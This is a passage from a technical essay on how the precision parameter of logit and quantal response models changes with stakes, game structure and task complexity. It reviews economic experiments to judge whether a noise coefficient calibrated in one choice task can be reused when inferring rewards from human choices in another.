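From game A to game B, only the column player's payoffs grow, and only the column player's λ changes much, falling by a factor of 3.7. From B to C, the row player's payoffs grow fourfold and that player's λ falls by a factor of 6, while the column player's λ rises slightly. Within each role, this is close to scale-free choice. The roles also differ without any change in stakes, since in game A one player's λ is almost ten times the other's.

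These figures are rough. In game B, uncertainty about how often row players chose U is enough by itself to put the column player's λ anywhere between about 0.7 and 3.2. In game D, the row players' frequency of 55% is not statistically distinguishable from 50%, at which the column player would have no reason to prefer either option. The 7.2 comes from dividing by the difference in expected payoff between those options, which could be zero, so it is close to meaningless.

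Estimating λ from observed frequencies can also give a very different value from the equilibrium search. Bland and Turocy trace this to the payoff scale, which the first method takes from the expected payoff gaps that players happened to face and the second takes, roughly speaking, from all the payoffs in the game. If we give both roles in game A the same λ and use the observed frequencies, the best fit is 0.56, compared with 5.41 from the equilibrium search. A researcher who estimates λ with one method and applies it with the other could therefore be off by a factor of about ten, even if the stakes stay the same.

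### Why a different error curve would not help

Friedman proves that replacing the logit curve with another S-shaped curve can't fix the sensitivity to stakes if only the gaps between payoffs matter. With two options that pay 3 and 2, multiplying both payoffs by four gives 12 and 8, a gap of 4. If only the gap matters, people must treat 12 against 8 as they treat 6 against 2. If the multiplication also changes nothing, they must treat 6 against 2 as they treat 3 against 2, which means they ignore how much better the better option is.

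The proof also covers a rule that is almost scale-free, because such a rule must be almost insensitive to gaps. It applies to the model in which λ differs between people too, provided the mix of people stays the same from game to game, because the average of many logit curves still depends only on the gap.

If choices depend on the ratios of payoffs, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change the predictions. Under the simplest ratio rule, which goes back to Luce, an option's probability is its payoff divided by the sum of all the payoffs. People would then choose 3 over 2 with 60% probability, and likewise 12 over 8. Goeree and colleagues point out that the rule works only for positive payoffs and that adding a constant to every payoff changes the predictions. With 100 added to each, the 60% becomes 50.2%. Rewards in machine learning are often negative and have no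 natural zero, so the ratio rule removes the need to know their scale but makes the predictions depend on an unknown zero point.

Risk aversion is a partial solution of the same kind. If utility is the square root of money, multiplying the money by four only doubles the utility gaps. The person who was right 80% of the time is then right 94% of the time instead of 99.6%. Removing the effect entirely would require logarithmic utility, which turns the logit rule into a ratio rule. When Friedman adds risk aversion to QRE, it fits the four games much better, but still worse than a model in which the errors are not in the choices.

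### Errors about the other player

In that model, which Friedman calls noisy belief equilibrium, players always take the action that looks best, but they misjudge what the other player will do. In game A, the row player should choose U whenever the chance of L is above 10%. Suppose the column player chooses L 22% of the time. Some row players will guess 30% and choose U, while others will guess 5% and choose D. The fitted size of these errors implies that about three quarters of row players choose U.

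Multiplying the row player's payoffs by four changes neither the 10% threshold nor the guesses, so the model predicts the same play in A, B and C. Its noise parameter, τ, is the spread of the guesses on a log-odds scale. Fitted to each game separately, τ is 1.43, 1.47, 1.75 and 1.34, and a single value for all four games is consistent with the data (p = 0.55). The model overpredicts U in game A, at 75% against the 64% observed, but a τ measured in one of these games would have transferred to the others much better than a λ.

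Friedman's thesis, *Stochasticity in Games* (2020), supports part of this explanation with direct measurements. In an experiment done with Jeremy Ward, it recorded both what people chose and what they expected the other player to choose. Noise in choices and noise in beliefs both mattered. People in different roles also misjudged the other player in qualitatively different ways, even though everyone saw and played the same games. This undermines the assumption that players' expectations are correct, which the separate λ for each role depends on.

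The source of the errors matters for reward learning. Someone comparing two paths on a board, with every tile value on the screen, has no opponent to misjudge. Any mistakes come from adding the values incorrectly or not paying attention, and these may well become rarer when more money is at stake. The finding that stakes hardly affect play in matching pennies is therefore weak evidence about such tasks. It is more relevant to target tasks in which people have to guess what will happen, such as choosing a route through traffic or a medical treatment.

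### Precision as something people choose

λ might also change because people decide how careful to be. In Friedman (2020), *Endogenous quantal response equilibrium*, each player first chooses a λ, paying a cost for it, and then plays the game with that level of noise. Gressani (2015), in *Endogeneous quantal response equilibrium for normal form games*, had earlier proposed a similar trade-off, in which players also estimate how rational their rivals are.

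A one-person example shows what this implies for calibration. Suppose that the better option pays 1 more than the other, and that each unit of λ costs 0.16 in effort. The person keeps raising λ until the next small increase costs as much as it gains. If P is the probability of choosing the better option and k is the factor that multiplies the payoffs, this happens when

k²·P·(1 − P) = 0.16.

At the original stakes (k = 1), P is 80% and λ is 1.39. When the payoffs are four times as large, P·(1 − P) must fall to 0.01, so P rises to 99% and λ falls to 1.15. The person makes far fewer mistakes even though their λ is lower.

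This holds more generally, as long as each extra unit of precision takes at least as much effort as the one before. After a fourfold increase in stakes, the person could cut λ to a quarter of its value and choose exactly as before with less effort. But avoiding a mistake is now worth four times as much, so the person does better to cut λ by less. A chosen λ can therefore explain why the coefficient falls when the stakes rise, though it can't explain scale-free choice. Friedman confirms in the 2022 paper that the proof about payoff gaps applies to the cost model.

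The example also doesn't easily account for how far λ fell from game A to game C. With a constant cost per unit of λ, λ would fall by a factor of 2.7 only if the person were already right about 99.7% of the time at the lower stakes, and play in game A was far less accurate than that. λ can also rise with the stakes. If each unit of λ cost 0.3 in this example, the person would make no effort at the original stakes and choose at random, but would start making an effort once the payoffs were four times as large.

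*Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) derives λ differently, from the idea that people make fewer errors as they gain experience. In some games, though, greater accuracy makes behaviour unstable, because each player keeps reacting to the other's latest change. The paper defines the barrier to learning as the highest λ that players can reach from the lowest accuracy while behaviour stays stable at every level below it.

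In this process payoffs matter only through their product with λ. If we multiply everybody's payoffs by four, the barrier falls to a quarter of its previous value and people play exactly as before, so this account implies an α of 1. The proof about payoff gaps doesn't apply here because λ depends on the whole game, not just on the gaps a player faces. This is discouraging for calibration, because if λ depends on how stable a game is, a researcher who measures it in one game learns about that game and possibly very little about the people who played it.

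### Other games and larger stakes

Matching pennies is unusual because a rational player has no single best choice. Pulford, Colman and Loomes (2018), in *Incentive Magnitude Effects in Experimental Games*, used 12 games with three or four options per player. One group of 47 people played with ordinary payoffs, and another 47 played with all payoffs multiplied by five. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly in any game, and the lowest p-value was 0.10.

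With only 47 people in each group, a test on one game would miss a change of 10 percentage points, but a fixed λ predicts much larger changes. In the sixth game, 30 of the 47 people with ordinary payoffs chose option C, 13 chose B and 4 chose A. If expectations and λ stay the same, multiplying the payoffs by five raises each option's share to the fifth power before we rescale the shares to sum to one. About 46 of the 47 people with the larger payoffs should then have chosen C, but 27 did, slightly fewer than in the group with ordinary payoffs.

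The participants' own explanations suggest a reason. When they rated ten possible ways of choosing, random choice got the lowest rating in both groups, while avoiding a payoff of zero and maximising the two players' total were among the highest. If one person consistently avoids zeros and another consistently aims for the best joint result, their choices differ, and that difference counts as noise in a model that assumes everyone has the same goal. More money doesn't remove this kind of noise. Higher stakes may also have changed the goals, since people with the larger payoffs were less likely to report aiming for the highest payoff available to them (p = 0.004).

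Friedman lists studies that found no effect from changing the stakes in two-player betting games and in games about contributing to a shared fund. Other studies found effects in centipede games, in ultimatum games (where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse), and in larger games that players can solve by ruling out bad options one after another. Friedman thinks the effects are usually small unless the stakes grow by a very large factor and the game requires several steps of reasoning.

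The centipede game shows both conditions. Two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger share of a growing sum or pass it to the other player. In an example from Goeree and colleagues, the first player can take $4 and leave the other $1, or pass, in which case the second can take $8 and leave $2. Someone who reasons backwards from the last turn concludes that the first player should take immediately. In laboratory games with modest payoffs, fewer than 10% of first players did. When the possible payoffs reached thousands of dollars, people took the money more often, but most games still did not come close to the rational prediction.

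This looks like higher stakes reducing errors, which is a reason not to assume that an α near 1 holds at every level of stakes. But taking the money is also the safer choice, so people who became more cautious would behave the same way. We also can't learn what happens when someone chooses between jobs from an experiment that raises the top prize from 90 cents to $3.60.

There is good evidence that people become more cautious as stakes rise. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave people choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, and multiplied the payoffs by 20, 50 and 90. People became sharply more risk averse as real payoffs grew, while the same increases in imaginary money made little difference. The square-root utility used earlier can't account for this, because multiplying every prize by 20 multiplies every utility by √20 and leaves the preferred lottery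 the same. A change in stakes can therefore alter what people want as well as how accurately they choose it, and a β measured at low stakes would have to account for both changes.

### Dividing payoffs by their range

A simple fix is to express each payoff as a fraction of the range between the best and worst payoffs in the task. The coefficient on these fractions is λ times the range, and it has no units. This approach assumes that people judge a difference relative to the amounts involved. For example, a $5 difference matters when choosing lunch but hardly matters when buying a house. Multiplying all the payoffs by four leaves the fractions unchanged, so a fixed coefficient predicts the same choice probabilities.

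We can also multiply each role's λ by the range of that role's payoffs. In game A the row player's payoffs run from 0 to 9 and the column player's from 0 to 1, so the row player's λ rises from 0.42 to 3.8 and the column player's stays at 4.0.

| Game | Row player's λ × range | Column player's λ × range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| B | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| C | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| D | 1.3 | 7.2 |

Before the adjustment, the largest λ was about 120 times the smallest. After it, the largest is about six times the smallest, or less than three times if we leave out game D. The adjustment also removes most of the difference between the roles in games A and B, which a change of units common to both players could not do. The adjustment looks promising, but it is based on eight rough estimates from one experiment.

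Dividing by the row player's range works worst in Game D. The range is smaller there, but the game also has a different structure, and the division corrects only for size. The four games vary too little in structure to show how much of the remaining difference comes from structure and how much from sampling error.

The rule also depends on payoffs that never occur. Suppose we add to game A an option that would make the row player lose 91, and that nobody would ever choose. The row player's range grows from 9 to 100, and the coefficient per unit of payoff shrinks to 9% of its old value. Under the rule, someone who was right 80% of the time in a choice between two ordinary options would now be right only 53% of the time. It's hard to believe that an option everyone ignores would have such an effect, so a researcher would need a way to decide which payoffs people compare.

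In the target task, the researcher doesn't know the rewards or their range. If people judge differences in reward relative to the range, the researcher can infer each difference only as a fraction of that range. Someone choosing between snacks and someone choosing between houses could then produce identical data, and no coefficient measured beforehand would show which of them had more at stake.

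## Whether one precision fits different games

Multiplying every payoff by four leaves the structure of a game unchanged. A calibrated coefficient usually has to hold under a bigger change, because the target task offers different options with different consequences. Economists study such changes with games because they can alter a single cell of a payoff table or generate thousands of new tables at random.

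The invariance assumption has a formal statement. Let u be a player's payoff function, and let ε = (ε₁, …, ε_J) be the errors the player adds to the expected payoffs of the J available actions before taking the one with the largest total. If F is the joint distribution of these errors, invariance means that

F(ε | u) = F(ε) for every ε and every payoff function u.

A logit model with the same λ in every game satisfies this condition. So do many other models, because the condition requires only that F not change with the payoffs. F can have any shape, and errors can be larger for one action than for another. Invariance is therefore a weaker claim than a constant λ, and if it fails, a constant λ fails too.

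### What a good fit to one game shows

QRE often fits the behaviour in a single game very well. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that such a fit is uninformative unless the researcher restricts the errors beforehand. In any game with a finite number of actions, any pattern of play that gives each action some chance of occurring is a QRE for some set of errors that average zero for each action.

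For example, suppose A pays 1 more than B, but a person picks B 90% of the time. We can assume the person perceives A's payoff correctly and misjudges B's. The error on B is +1.5 nine times in ten and −13.5 one time in ten, so it averages zero. B therefore looks better than A by 0.5 nine times in ten, and the model fits the 90% choice rate perfectly.

Requiring both errors to have the same distribution doesn't prevent this if they can be correlated. Let A's error be uniform between −7.5 and 7.5. B's error is A's error plus 1.5, except that we subtract 15 when the sum is above 7.5. Both errors are then uniform over the same range, but B's is larger by 1.5 in 90% of cases, and the person again picks B 90% of the time.

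The logit rule is stricter because it treats errors as independent and implies that people choose a better action more often than a worse one. But in a choice between two options with a single known payoff gap, λ can be set to match any success rate from 50% to just below 100% exactly. This is another reason to vary the gap in a calibration.

The theorem matters more when the payoffs are unknown, because if any behaviour is compatible with any payoffs, behaviour in one game reveals nothing about them, not even which action is better. A researcher can learn about payoffs only by making assumptions about the errors, such as the logit rule, or by comparing several games and assuming that something stays fixed between them.

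Haile and colleagues found that most studies of QRE had estimated a new λ for each version of a game, and so had not tested whether one λ fits them all. The few that held the error distribution fixed had mixed results. A fixed distribution explained how behaviour changed between versions of the traveller's dilemma, a game in which two people each claim a sum of money and the lower claim largely determines what both receive. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey formally tested a fixed distribution on first-price auctions and rejected it. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly across different games, and suspected that the errors grow with the payoffs.

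Haile and colleagues are undecided about whether errors should grow with the payoffs. If errors grew in proportion to the payoff differences, mistakes that lose a lot of payoff would no longer be rarer than mistakes that lose a little, and QRE would lose one of its appealing features.

### A test that allows any error distribution

A common λ may fit badly because the errors changed between games or because the logit curve has the wrong shape. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2018) presents a test that separates these explanations because it doesn't assume any particular curve.

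With two actions, the test is simple. Let Δ be the expected payoff of A minus that of B, and p the probability of choosing A. A player picks A whenever B's error exceeds A's by less than Δ. If the distribution of errors is fixed, raising Δ can only add cases in which this happens, so p can't fall. For two games numbered 0 and 1, invariance therefore requires

(Δ₁ − Δ₀)·(p₁ − p₀) ≥ 0.

Suppose someone picks A 80% of the time when it pays 1 more than B, and 70% of the time when it pays 3 more. The change in A's payoff advantage times the change in the probability of choosing A is 2 × (−0.10) = −0.2, and no fixed error distribution can produce a negative product. Row players in McKelvey and colleagues' matching pennies experiment showed a mild version of this pattern. At the higher stakes, their expected gain from U rose from about 1.4 to 6.4, but they chose it slightly less often, though the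 drop was within sampling error.

Passing the test is much less informative about λ than failing it. Someone who picks A 80% of the time at a gap of 1 and 81% of the time at a gap of 4 satisfies the inequality, but their λ under the logit rule falls from 1.39 to 0.36.

With three or more actions, we have to compare games in loops. Let m number the games in a loop that ends where it began, and let j number the actions, with expected payoffs u and choice probabilities p. Invariance then requires

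Σₘ Σⱼ (uⱼ,ₘ₊₁ − uⱼ,ₘ)·pⱼ,ₘ ≤ 0.

The inner sum is how much a player's expected payoff would change in the next game if the player kept choosing as before. If the total around the loop were positive, the player would do better in at least one game, even allowing for the errors, by copying the previous game's choice pattern.

### Four card games

Melo and colleagues applied the test to four versions of a card game that resembles matching pennies. Each player calls 1, 2 or joker. In the first version, the row player gets 30 points if the players call different numbers or both call joker, and 10 otherwise. The column player gets 10 when the row player gets 30, and 30 otherwise. The other versions change only the row player's payoffs. In the second, the row player gets 55 points instead of 30 when both call joker. In the third, the row player gets 25 instead of 10 when both call the same number,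 and in the fourth, 20 instead of 10 when both call 1.

The participants were 96 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, in three sessions. In each of the first two sessions, people played two of the games for 20 rounds each, and in the third they played all four for 10 rounds each. Everyone took both roles, changed opponents every round, and earned 0.9 cents per point plus $7 for attending.

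When all players' choices were pooled, the test rejected invariance at the 5% level, with a statistic of 68.2 against a critical value of 30.0. The entire violation came from the row players, whose payoffs differed between games.

For example, in the first game, calling 2 earned row players about 0.3 points more than calling 1, and on average they called 2 more often (35% of the time, compared with 27% for 1). In the fourth game, the advantage of calling 2 rose to about 1.9 points, yet they called 2 less often than 1 (22% compared with 47%). Perhaps they called 1 because of the new 20-point payoff, even though column players called 1 almost half the time and calling 2 against a 1 earned 30.

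Melo and colleagues then tested each person separately. They rejected invariance for 29 of the 96 people at the 5% level, 37 at the 10% level and 41, still fewer than half, at the 20% level. If invariance held for everyone, we would expect about 5 rejections at the 5% level, so the errors of a sizeable minority seem to change with the payoffs.

For the people who passed the test, the result is weak support for a fixed error distribution. Each person made only 40 choices, spread over two to four games and two roles, which is too few to detect a moderate violation. The test also allowed each person's error distribution to have any shape, so passing means only that some fixed distribution could have produced that person's choices.

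Melo and colleagues attribute the contrast between the pooled and individual results to differences between people, but such differences can't explain it alone. The inequality adds up choice probabilities, so if everyone in a group satisfies it, the group's average does too, provided the same people play every game and expect the same behaviour from their opponents. Here the sessions used different games, so the mix of people changed from one game to the next, and people may also have expected different behaviour from their opponents. The pooled rejection therefore rules out a single error distribution for all row players, but it doesn't show how many individuals' errors changed. This is a reason to calibrate each person separately instead of using a group's coefficient.

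The pooled result also assumes that people care only about their expected number of points. When Melo and colleagues allowed for risk aversion, their conclusions stayed the same.

### Fitting one λ to many games

Even if invariance fails, a single λ may still predict behaviour reasonably well. Wright and Leyton-Brown converted the payoffs from ten earlier studies to expected cents and combined the data, which covered 142 games and 13,863 choices. They repeatedly fitted models to nine tenths of the games and predicted play in the rest.

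The model they recommend combines logit noise with limited reasoning about the other player. Some people, at level 0, choose at random. Those at level 1 respond to level 0, those at level 2 respond to a mix of levels 0 and 1, and so on. Everyone above level 0 has the same precision, λ, estimated at 0.20 with payoffs measured in cents. At that value, people choose the better of two options 88% of the time when it pays 10 cents more. Allowing a different λ at each level barely improved the predictions.

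A coefficient can transfer only together with the model that produced it. The value of 0.20 comes from a model in which a third of people choose at random. With two options, a plain logit rule fitted to the whole group would give 0.11 at a gap of 10 cents and 0.05 at a gap of 30 cents, because the random third do not choose better as the gap grows. In a related model with separate precisions, Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated 0.16 for level 1 and 0.56 for level 2.

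The individual studies gave quite different parameter values. The pooled data still produced a narrow range of plausible values for λ, because a large sample gives a precise average even when the studies differ. Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest 0.20 as a starting point and advise refitting for each application because groups of people behave differently.

Researchers have also fitted a single λ to a set of two-action games that the economists Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura had people play repeatedly. Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, reports a best-fitting value of 1.05 and uses it to infer a hidden payoff from how often the players chose each action, as a reward-learning system does. On average, the inferred payoffs were closer to the truth than those from a method that assumes perfect play. They were also very close to the truth more often than those from a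 method based on regret, but had a higher mean squared error because some of the errors were large.

Large errors may come partly from a division in the formula. If the hidden payoff occurs only when the other player chooses L, the method uses the choices to estimate that payoff's contribution to the average, then divides the contribution by the frequency of L. When L occurs 10% of the time, any error in the contribution grows tenfold. The value of 1.05 came from the same games with every payoff visible, so this does not test whether a value calibrated on some games can be used to infer payoffs in others.

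### When one action stands out

Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026) write in *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* that values of λ fitted to different games may differ by an order of magnitude. Their main example comes from two variants of matching pennies. In the symmetric game, each player gets 8 for winning and 4 for losing. One variant raises the row player's prize for (U, L) from 8 to 32, and the other lowers it to 4.4. Row players chose U 96% of the time in the first variant and 8% in the second.

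If we assume the players' expectations are correct, the row players' λ is 2.84 with the large prize and 5.09 with the small one, while the column players' λ is 0.45 and 0.41. The tenfold difference is therefore between the two roles. Within each role, λ changes by less than a factor of two, and the column players' λ would have transferred very well from one prize to the other.

The row players' λ is high because they strongly preferred one action even though it paid only slightly more. With the large prize, U earned 1.1 more than D on average, and with the small prize, D earned 0.5 more than U. Kovach and Tserenjigmid suggest that some actions are focal, meaning they stand out for reasons other than their expected payoff, and their model gives these actions a fixed bonus. A λ of 0.42 and a bonus of 5.5 reproduce all four choice frequencies in the two games to within two percentage points.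 Without a bonus, the best common λ is 0.63, which predicts that row players choose U 79% of the time with the large prize and 35% with the small one. They actually chose it 96% and 8% of the time.

This is a good fit for two parameters, but the researcher also has to decide which actions are focal. Kovach and Tserenjigmid propose a rule that uses only the payoff table. For each action, we find the most a player could miss out on by choosing it, and count the action as focal if this amount is no more than the average across all the player's actions. With the large prize, a player could miss out on at most 4 by choosing U and 28 by choosing D, so U is focal. With the small prize, D is focal.

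The bonus is several times larger than the real difference in payoff. A reward-learning system that used the correct λ but ignored the bonus would treat most of it as reward. The bonus is like the default discussed earlier, except that it applies to a different action when the payoffs change, so a researcher couldn't measure it once and subtract it everywhere.

A second example, a game between an attacker and a defender, shows that a fitted λ can be unreliable. Row players chose U 59% of the time although D had the higher payoff, which no positive λ can explain. But payoffs in this game were between 2 and 8 in size, and D's advantage was only about 0.03, which is too small to measure λ.

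Changing the list of options can also break invariance. If the errors on the original options stay the same, adding an option can only take choices away from them. But Kovach and Tserenjigmid cite many experiments on the attraction effect, in which people choosing between x and y pick y more often after the researcher adds a third option that is clearly worse than y but not clearly worse than x. Other researchers have found the same effect in games. A coefficient measured on pairs of options may therefore predict choices poorly when the target task offers more options.

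### Letting precision depend on the game

Most of these experiments used only a few games, often chosen because people were known to play them strangely. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) instead used randomly generated games. In it, 4,673 paid participants in the United States played 20 games each online, making 93,460 decisions in total. Each game had two players with two actions each and whole-number payoffs from 1 to 50. Counting each role separately, there were 2,416 games, with about 39 decisions in each.

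People faced a new opponent in each game and received no feedback until the end, so the data record first reactions. Each person earned $2 plus 1 cent per point from one randomly chosen game. Since only one game in 20 counted, a difference of 10 points in one game was worth half a cent on average.

The basic model is a logit rule. Its precision, which Zhu and colleagues write as η (eta), plays the role of λ. The model also includes risk aversion and a fixed depth of reasoning. A level-1 player responds to an opponent who chooses at random, and a level-2 player responds to a level-1 opponent. In a richer version, players can believe that their opponent's precision differs from their own.

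To measure how well each model predicts, Zhu and colleagues use completeness, which places the model on a scale between random guessing and a neural network trained to predict choices directly from the payoff table. If E is the prediction error on games left out of the fitting,

completeness = (E of random guessing − E of the model) / (E of random guessing − E of the network).

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) give the underlying errors in a preprint of the paper with the same title. The mean squared error was 0.0875 for random guessing, 0.0073 for the network and 0.0218 for the level-1 model with a fixed precision. The level-1 model's completeness is therefore 0.0657/0.0802, or 82%. They make the same calculation with R², which is 1 when the predicted choice rates match the observed ones perfectly, and average the two results.

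The table gives completeness for the main models, along with R² on 500 new games that Zhu and colleagues used in a second experiment.

| Model | Completeness | R² on 500 new games |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium (perfect play) | 22% | 0.26 |
| Level 1, one precision for all games | 82% | 0.76 |
| Level 2, one precision and one belief about the opponent's precision | 86% | 0.81 |
| Level 2, with both depending on the game | 96% | 0.89 |
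| Mixed levels, with everything but risk aversion depending on the game | 97% | 0.91 |
| Neural network alone | 100% | 0.92 |

Nash equilibrium scored 24% in the preprint. Both figures overstate predictive accuracy because they use R² alone. By mean squared error, assuming perfect play did worse than guessing at random, because it assigns high probability to choices that many people don't make.

The fixed-precision models did far better. Part of their remaining error is unavoidable, because the observed frequencies come from only 39 decisions per game. This sampling noise adds roughly 0.004 to the mean squared error. The best fixed-precision model in the table had an error of 0.018, and the level-2 model with game-dependent precision had an error of 0.011. Letting precision vary between games therefore removed about half of the avoidable error.

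In the game-dependent models, a neural network computes the logit rule's precision for each game from its payoff table. Most of the improvement came from varying the players' own precision, which alone raised the completeness of the level-2 model from 86% to 94%.

The average precision was 9.28, with a 95% interval from 9.14 to 9.42. It is measured per unit of utility after correcting for risk aversion, so it isn't comparable with Wright and Leyton-Brown's 0.20 for each cent. If the interval was calculated over all 2,416 games, the standard deviation between games is about 3.5, and precisions of 6 and 13 would both be fairly ordinary. This is much less variation than the tenfold differences in matching pennies, but enough to distort inferred rewards. A system that assumed 9.28 in a game where the true precision was 6 would infer utility gaps about a third too small.

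### The complexity index

A neural network that sets the precision doesn't explain why choices are noisier in some games than in others. Zhu and colleagues therefore listed 18 features of a payoff table that might make a game harder, and used a regression that discards weak predictors to find which ones accounted for the network's precisions. Seven remained, and their weighted sum is the complexity index. A positive weight means that precision falls by the amount of the weight when the feature rises by one standard deviation.

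| Feature of the payoff table | Weight |
|---|---|
| Player's highest payoff minus the other player's highest payoff | 0.85 |
| An equilibrium gives both players their highest payoff | −0.80 |
| Variance of the player's payoffs within each action | 0.40 |
| Steps of reasoning before the best answer stops changing | 0.38 |
| Player's highest payoff | 0.30 |
| Excess dissimilarity | 0.28 |
| Difference between the players' payoffs when both use the same action | −0.09 |

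Excess dissimilarity measures how much the options trade off against each other. Suppose A pays 30 if the opponent plays C and 10 if the opponent plays D, while B pays 29 and 9. A is better by 1 either way, so the excess dissimilarity is 0. If B instead pays 10 and 28, and C and D are equally likely, A is still better by 1 on average, but it is 20 better in one case and 18 worse in the other. The excess dissimilarity is the average size of these differences minus the difference in averages, or 19 − 1 = 18. For a risk-neutral level-1 player, a fixed precision predicts the same choices in both comparisons, although the second is harder.

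In Zhu and colleagues' regression, precision was lower when the player's own highest payoff was larger, both in absolute terms and relative to the other player's. They had expected a higher maximum payoff to make a game easier. The result agrees with the matching pennies evidence that λ falls as a player's own stakes rise, and it comes from a far larger set of games, though with payoffs of at most 50 cents.

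The index accounts for only a third of the variation in the network's precisions. The network achieves 96% completeness with the entire payoff table as input, and a model that set precision from the seven features alone would be less accurate.

Some of the features may also reflect what people want instead of how accurately they choose. If people like outcomes that are good for both players, they will choose more consistently when one outcome is best for both. The model leaves out this preference, so the consistency would show up as higher estimated precision. Participants in Pulford and colleagues' games did report aiming for the best joint total. The distinction matters in reward learning, where the goal is to learn preferences as part of the reward and correct for errors.

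### Testing the index on new games

To check that the index measures difficulty, Zhu and colleagues ran a second, preregistered experiment with 500 newly generated games and 1,008 new participants. After each choice, participants also reported how certain they were that it was their best one.

In games with a higher complexity index, people took longer to choose (correlation 0.23) and were less certain about their choices (0.24). Their choices also responded less strongly to differences in expected utility. These results support the idea that difficulty causes some of the noise, since a preference for good joint outcomes wouldn't obviously make people slower or less certain. The correlations are modest, though. A correlation of 0.24 means the index accounts for about 6% of the variation in certainty between games.

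The same 500 games test transfer directly. Zhu and colleagues fitted the models to the first experiment and used them, unchanged, to predict the second. The level-2 model with fixed precision had an R² of 0.81 on the new games, slightly above its 0.79 on held-out games in the first experiment. A single precision value fitted to one large sample of games therefore predicted new people in new games as well as it had predicted the original group, even though the true precision seems to vary considerably. This is possible because a prediction test can miss large errors in the coefficient.

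The game-dependent models also kept their advantage, with an R² of 0.89 when the network set both precisions. They had learned a rule connecting payoff tables to precision, and it worked on tables the network had never seen. This is the best evidence so far that modeling precision as a function of the task can transfer better than using a constant.

The new games were still very similar to the old ones. The same program generated them, with two actions per player and the same range of payoffs, and the participants came from the same website and used the same interface. The network also had over two thousand games to learn from, whereas a researcher calibrating a household robot might have 20 answers from one person. The researcher could more realistically learn the effect of task features from many people beforehand, then use the 20 answers to adjust the overall level of precision for that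 person. This would work only if people whose choices are noisier than average in one task are also noisier than average in others.

The features also come from the payoffs, which are unknown in the target task. A system could handle this by testing a list of candidate reward functions, as Ghosal and colleagues' system does. For each candidate, it would calculate how complex the choice would be if those rewards were correct, set the precision accordingly, and then calculate how probable the person's choices are. Precision would then vary between candidates, and an error in the function that sets precision would affect some candidates more than others. If that function set precision too low whenever payoffs were large, for example, the system would overestimate the chance of mistakes under candidates with large payoffs.

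## Choices made for assigned values and for one's own

A person who labels preferences for a learning system compares two options with several features each and picks the better one, with no opponent involved. Economists use almost the same format in discrete choice experiments, surveys that ask people to choose between, for example, two medical treatments with different waiting times, side effects and prices. The researcher then estimates how much each feature is worth to people.

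Choice experiments normally concern home-grown values, which people bring with them and researchers can't observe, so researchers can't tell whether an answer is right. Luchini and Watson (2014), in *Are choice experiments reliable?*, instead used induced values, which the researcher assigns, to check how often people choose what is best for them. They found that people often don't, and that paying them for good choices made little difference.

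### Tokens with priced features

*Discrete Choice under Oaths* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2019) extends this experiment. Participants choose between abstract tokens, which they buy at a stated cost and sell back to the experimenter for the sum of three amounts.

| Feature | Lowest value | Middle value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Small, £0.50 | Medium, £2.50 | Large, £4.00 |
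| Colour | Red, £1.00 | Yellow, £1.50 | Blue, £2.00 |
| Shape | Circle, £1.50 | Triangle, £3.00 | Square, £6.00 |

Students at the University of Aberdeen made nine choices on a computer. Each time they could buy one of two tokens or neither, and the correct choice was the token with the larger profit. Each token cost £2, £3 or £4. A small yellow square token, for example, sold for £8, so buying it for £3 made a profit of £5.

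In the basic version the choices were hypothetical, and everyone received £12 whatever they chose. In the paid version, one of the nine choices, drawn at random, counted for real. Some groups also had a calculator on the screen. Three further groups made hypothetical choices after signing an oath. The first group swore to tell the truth and give honest answers. The second swore to complete the tasks, and the third to fulfil their duties, to the best of their skill and knowledge. Each person took part in only one version.

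The table shows how often people chose correctly. The last column converts this figure to a coefficient for an invented choice, explained below.

| Version | Correct choices | β per pound |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 56.3% | 0.39 |
| Hypothetical, with calculator | 61.6% | 0.48 |
| Paid | 59.9% | 0.45 |
| Paid, with calculator | 64.9% | 0.54 |
| Hypothetical, oath to tell the truth | 78.3% | 0.82 |
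| Hypothetical, oath on the task | 63.7% | 0.52 |
| Hypothetical, oath on duty | 61.6% | 0.48 |

Someone choosing at random would be right a third of the time. Neither payment nor a calculator made a significant difference alone (p = 0.61 and 0.30), but together they helped a little (p = 0.04). People who had a calculator opened it for only about a quarter of their choices. With the truth oath, the error rate fell by half, from 43.7% to 21.7% (p < 0.001). Of the people who took the oath, 41% got all nine choices right, compared with only one person in the four versions without an oath.

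### From accuracy to β

Suppose that one token earns £3, the other earns £1, and buying neither earns nothing. Under the logit rule, the probability of the correct choice is

P = exp(3β) / [exp(3β) + exp(β) + 1].

An accuracy of 56.3% then gives a β of 0.39 per pound, and 78.3% gives 0.82. Scaling the invented profits would change every β in the table, but not the ratios between them. The β for the truth oath is therefore about twice the β for the basic version, although both versions use the same tokens and participants are not paid for good choices in either. If a researcher calibrated β under the oath and used it to interpret ordinary hypothetical answers, the inferred reward gaps would be a little under half their true size.

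The truth oath doesn't seem to work just by making people try harder. The median participant took 157 seconds over the nine choices in the basic version, 208 with the truth oath, 213 with the duty oath and 237 with the task oath. People who swore to do their best therefore spent at least as long as those who swore to be truthful, but were much less accurate. Jacquemet and colleagues suggest that people who took the other oaths deliberately chose the wrong token even after careful thought. This is hard to understand, because nobody gained anything by picking a worse token. Perhaps participants took the word "truth" to mean that each question had a correct answer, and without it some of them chose the token they liked. The data for the basic version came from the 2014 study, so some of the difference between it and the oath versions may come from differences between the groups of students.

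The errors were also systematic. In the paid version with a calculator, people were right 85% to 95% of the time in six of the nine pairs, but only 5%, 10% and 31% of the time in the other three. In the pair with 31%, the better token earned £7 more than the other, and no positive β can explain why most people turned it down. They probably shared a rule of thumb, or a misunderstanding, that happens to give the right answer in six pairs. The basic version may well have had the same problem, because 45% of its participants got exactly six choices right, compared with about 22% if everyone had made independent mistakes at the average rate.

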